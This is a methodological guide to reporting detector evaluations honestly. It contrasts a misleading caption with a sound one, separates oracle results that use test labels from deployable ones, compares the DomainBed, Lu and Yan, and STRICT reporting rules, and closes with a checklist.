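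### A misleading caption and a sound one

Here is a caption that uses only correct figures from the table and still misleads:

> Our detector achieves 84.0% accuracy at a false-positive rate of only 5%, approaching the upper bound of 90.0%.

A sound caption is longer:

> The table shows accuracy on 2,000 questions when a model retries each flagged answer once. With a threshold set on last month's answers, the detector raises accuracy from 80.0% to 82.2% (a gain of 2.2 points, paired 95% interval 0.7 to 3.7). It flags 12% of correct answers, against a target of 5%. The last two rows use test labels that an operator would not have. If the labels are correct, no detector could exceed 90.0% with this retry procedure. The intervals include uncertainty from sampling the questions but not from sampling the calibration answers.

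The first change replaces 84.0% with 82.2%, because an operator would need the test labels to get the higher figure. For the same reason, the false-positive rate changes to 12%, which is more than twice the target.

The correct caption also gives the model's score on its own, which is 80.0%. The deployable detector covers only 22% of the distance from 80.0% to 90.0%, and even the oracle threshold, at 84.0%, covers only 40%. Without the 80.0% figure, a reader could think 84.0% is close to 90.0%.

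The revised caption replaces "upper bound" with a statement of what the 90.0% limits and under what condition. A system with a better way of retrying answers could exceed 90.0%, but a reader of the first caption might think that no system could.

The last sentence covers a source of error that the intervals leave out. A different sample of 1,000 calibration answers would have given a slightly different threshold.

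### What existing rules add

Researchers building a classifier for an unfamiliar kind of image have no images of that kind to use when choosing its settings, and many have not reported how they chose them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is part of the method, so a method without a rule for making it is incomplete.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the DomainBed benchmark, allows researchers to evaluate an incomplete method with an oracle as a step toward a complete one, provided they label the results as oracle results, compare them only with baselines that had the same help, and limit access to the test labels. Without a limit, researchers could train on the test data. In DomainBed, each method may try 20 combinations of settings and must use the final checkpoint for each.

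DomainBed also uses 20% of the test pictures to choose settings and the other 80% to measure accuracy. This removes most of the luck in choosing and scoring on the same items, so the average gain of about 2 points mostly reflects the benefit of tuning on labelled pictures of the new kind. The oracle score isn't a strict upper bound, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge, because the limit of 20 settings may exclude better ones. On one dataset of household objects, ordinary training scored 67.1% with oracle selection and 67.5% without it.

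Lu and Yan's recommendations for graph-anomaly detection also ask researchers to say what data they used for choosing settings and checkpoints, and to mark test-selected results as diagnostic upper bounds. They add several items that DomainBed doesn't cover:

- Fix the direction of the score before seeing results, because reversing it afterwards uses the test labels.
- For a reused baseline, give its source, code version, definition of an anomaly and selection rule.
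- Include simple reference methods. On the AIDS dataset, a method that uses only the number of nodes and edges and the density of each graph reached an AUROC of 98.7, so a high score there says little about a neural network.
- Release the scores of every graph and checkpoint.

Moon and colleagues wrote six requirements for intrusion detection, which they call STRICT after their initials:

- Strict labels: an alarm is correct only if the flagged item itself has an attack label. Any credit for neighbouring items goes in a separate figure.
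- Top-B budgets: report how many attacks appear among the B highest scores, for values of B fixed in advance, and give the results of the real alarm threshold separately.
- Replicated members: train several models and report their number, mean, range and an interval.
- Independent selection: use no test attack labels to choose a checkpoint, setting or threshold.
- Chronological splits: training data come before validation data, which come before test data.
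- Transparent scores: release each item's score from each model, with the labels and settings.

The second requirement gives a deployable figure without a calibrated threshold, because an operator who can read 100 alarms can read the 100 highest-scoring items once a period is over. Moon and colleagues also report the smallest budget that reaches every attack, which is an oracle figure because finding it requires the labels. It can also be fragile when many items have the same score. In one of their set-ups, the average smallest budget could be anywhere from 24 to 46,639 depending on how the evaluator ordered the ties.

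STRICT gives each requirement its own verdict (satisfied, violated, partial, not established or not applicable) and has no total score. If researchers chose a model with test labels, the selection wasn't independent, however well the study meets the other requirements. Moon and colleagues judged that their own replicated comparisons satisfied the first three requirements and only partly satisfied the others.

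The three sets of rules differ on some points:

| | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Lu and Yan | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on separate labelled items from the test source | An oracle result | Allowed if the final evaluation uses other graphs | Allowed if declared and separate from the test |
| What the oracle arm may search in their own experiments | 20 combinations of settings, final checkpoint only | Checkpoints from one run, up to a stopping rule | Seven checkpoints per model |
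| Repetition | Whole study three times, with new settings each time | All seeds or their mean | Several models, with mean, range and interval |
| Order in time | No rule | No rule | Training, then validation, then test |

The papers disagree less in the first row than they seem to. DomainBed's methods are supposed to work without any data from the new setting, so using even separate labelled examples from it would violate that condition. The second row means that gaps from the three papers aren't comparable.

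None of the three covers what happens after an alarm. An evaluator who follows all of them still needs to add the row without a detector and the column for the downstream outcome.

### When no label-free rule works well

A detector may have good checkpoints but no reliable way to find them without labels. The evaluator can then report the poor deployable score, with the oracle score in the marked block as evidence that better checkpoints exist. In DomainBed's terms, such a detector is incomplete.

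A label-free selection rule has to be fixed in advance. Trying several and reporting the best one uses anomaly labels, because the AUROC scores that decide which is best are computed from them. Lu and Yan's results show how much this could distort a comparison. Among their 21 detectors, GLADMamba ranks third when they use the last checkpoint, with an average AUROC of 69.8, and twelfth when they choose the checkpoint on held-out normal graphs, with 63.7. If two rules seem equally reasonable, both results should appear.

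Another option is to claim only that the detector works when some labelled anomalies are available, and to choose the checkpoint on a separate sample of them. The gain over choosing on held-out normal graphs may be small. It averaged 1.86 points in Lu and Yan's split-half check.

### When an older baseline has only an oracle figure

The best solution is to rerun the older detector under the same rules as the new one. If that isn't possible, the copied figure should go in a separate block with its source and selection rule, and be left out of the ranking.

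Subtracting a typical selection gain from the copied figure won't work, because the gain varies too much. Moon and colleagues found that average attack detection precision was lower at the last checkpoint in 26 of 30 combinations of detector and dataset. The median drop was 0.032, but the drops for the four versions they studied most closely were between 0.16 and 0.33.

Copied figures also differ from new runs for reasons other than selection. Hossain and colleagues reran two older detectors, choosing the epoch by test score, as they believe the original researchers did. DEMO scored 6.6 AUROC points below its published figure on one graph and 2.0 points above it on another. NSReg scored 3.7 to 9.7 points higher than published on all four graphs with a published figure. A copied oracle figure is therefore not an upper bound on the older detector's performance, and a new detector can beat that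 figure without outperforming the older detector.

If the older detector can't run at all, the evaluator should say so. For example, DEMO would need a 2.17-terabyte table for the largest graph in that study. A cell left blank for this reason is different from one the evaluator left blank to save time.

### When there is room for one number

The headline figure should be the gain an operator would get over having no detector, which is 2.2 points in the invented table. If the field expects a detection score instead, recall at the frozen threshold is the best choice, but it needs the realised false-positive rate beside it. An evaluator who has room for only one figure should use the downstream gain, because it already includes the harm from false alarms.

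A paper about the oracle gap itself is an exception. In their abstract, Lu and Yan report that choosing checkpoints with test labels added 5.12 points over using the last checkpoint. This is a sound headline because it describes the effect of the labels and can't be mistaken for a detector's score.

### When to leave the oracle arm out

An oracle arm that copies the labels is pointless if the evaluation scores only the detector's verdicts. It's also of little use when label errors are as large as the gap it is meant to measure.

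An oracle threshold or checkpoint isn't worth reporting when the test set has only about ten real cases. The resulting score mostly reflects luck, and ten cases are too few to split into one set for choosing the threshold or checkpoint and another for scoring it.

Someone who has already seen the best threshold on the test set can't choose a deployable one without being influenced by it. A team that expects to keep developing the detector on the same test set should run the oracle arm at the end or on a different set.

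### Checklist

1. Write down what the detector is supposed to need, and list the labels an operator would have under that claim.
2. Fix the threshold rule, checkpoint rule, settings and score direction before looking at any test score.
3. Run the deployable arm and save its results before running the oracle arm.
4. Include an arm without a detector, and use the same response to an alarm in every arm.
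5. Name each arm by what it receives. Avoid "best", "tuned" and "oracle" without further explanation.
6. For each arm, state which labels it used, where they entered, how many there were and whether an operator would have them. Write "not established" where you don't know.
7. Give recall, the realised false-positive rate and the downstream outcome from the same model at the same threshold.
8. Put oracle rows in a marked block, without ranks or bold type.
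9. Put copied baselines in another block, with source, code version, definition of a real case and selection rule.
10. Report the gap between the oracle and deployable arms with a paired interval. State the unit (questions, runs or datasets) and how many there were.
11. Say what each oracle figure limits and which conditions for a true upper bound hold.
12. Take the abstract, the conclusion and the ablations from deployable arms.
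13. Show each caption to someone who hasn't read the paper, and ask which figure an operator would get.
14. Release every item's score from every run and checkpoint, with the labels and the code that chose between them.
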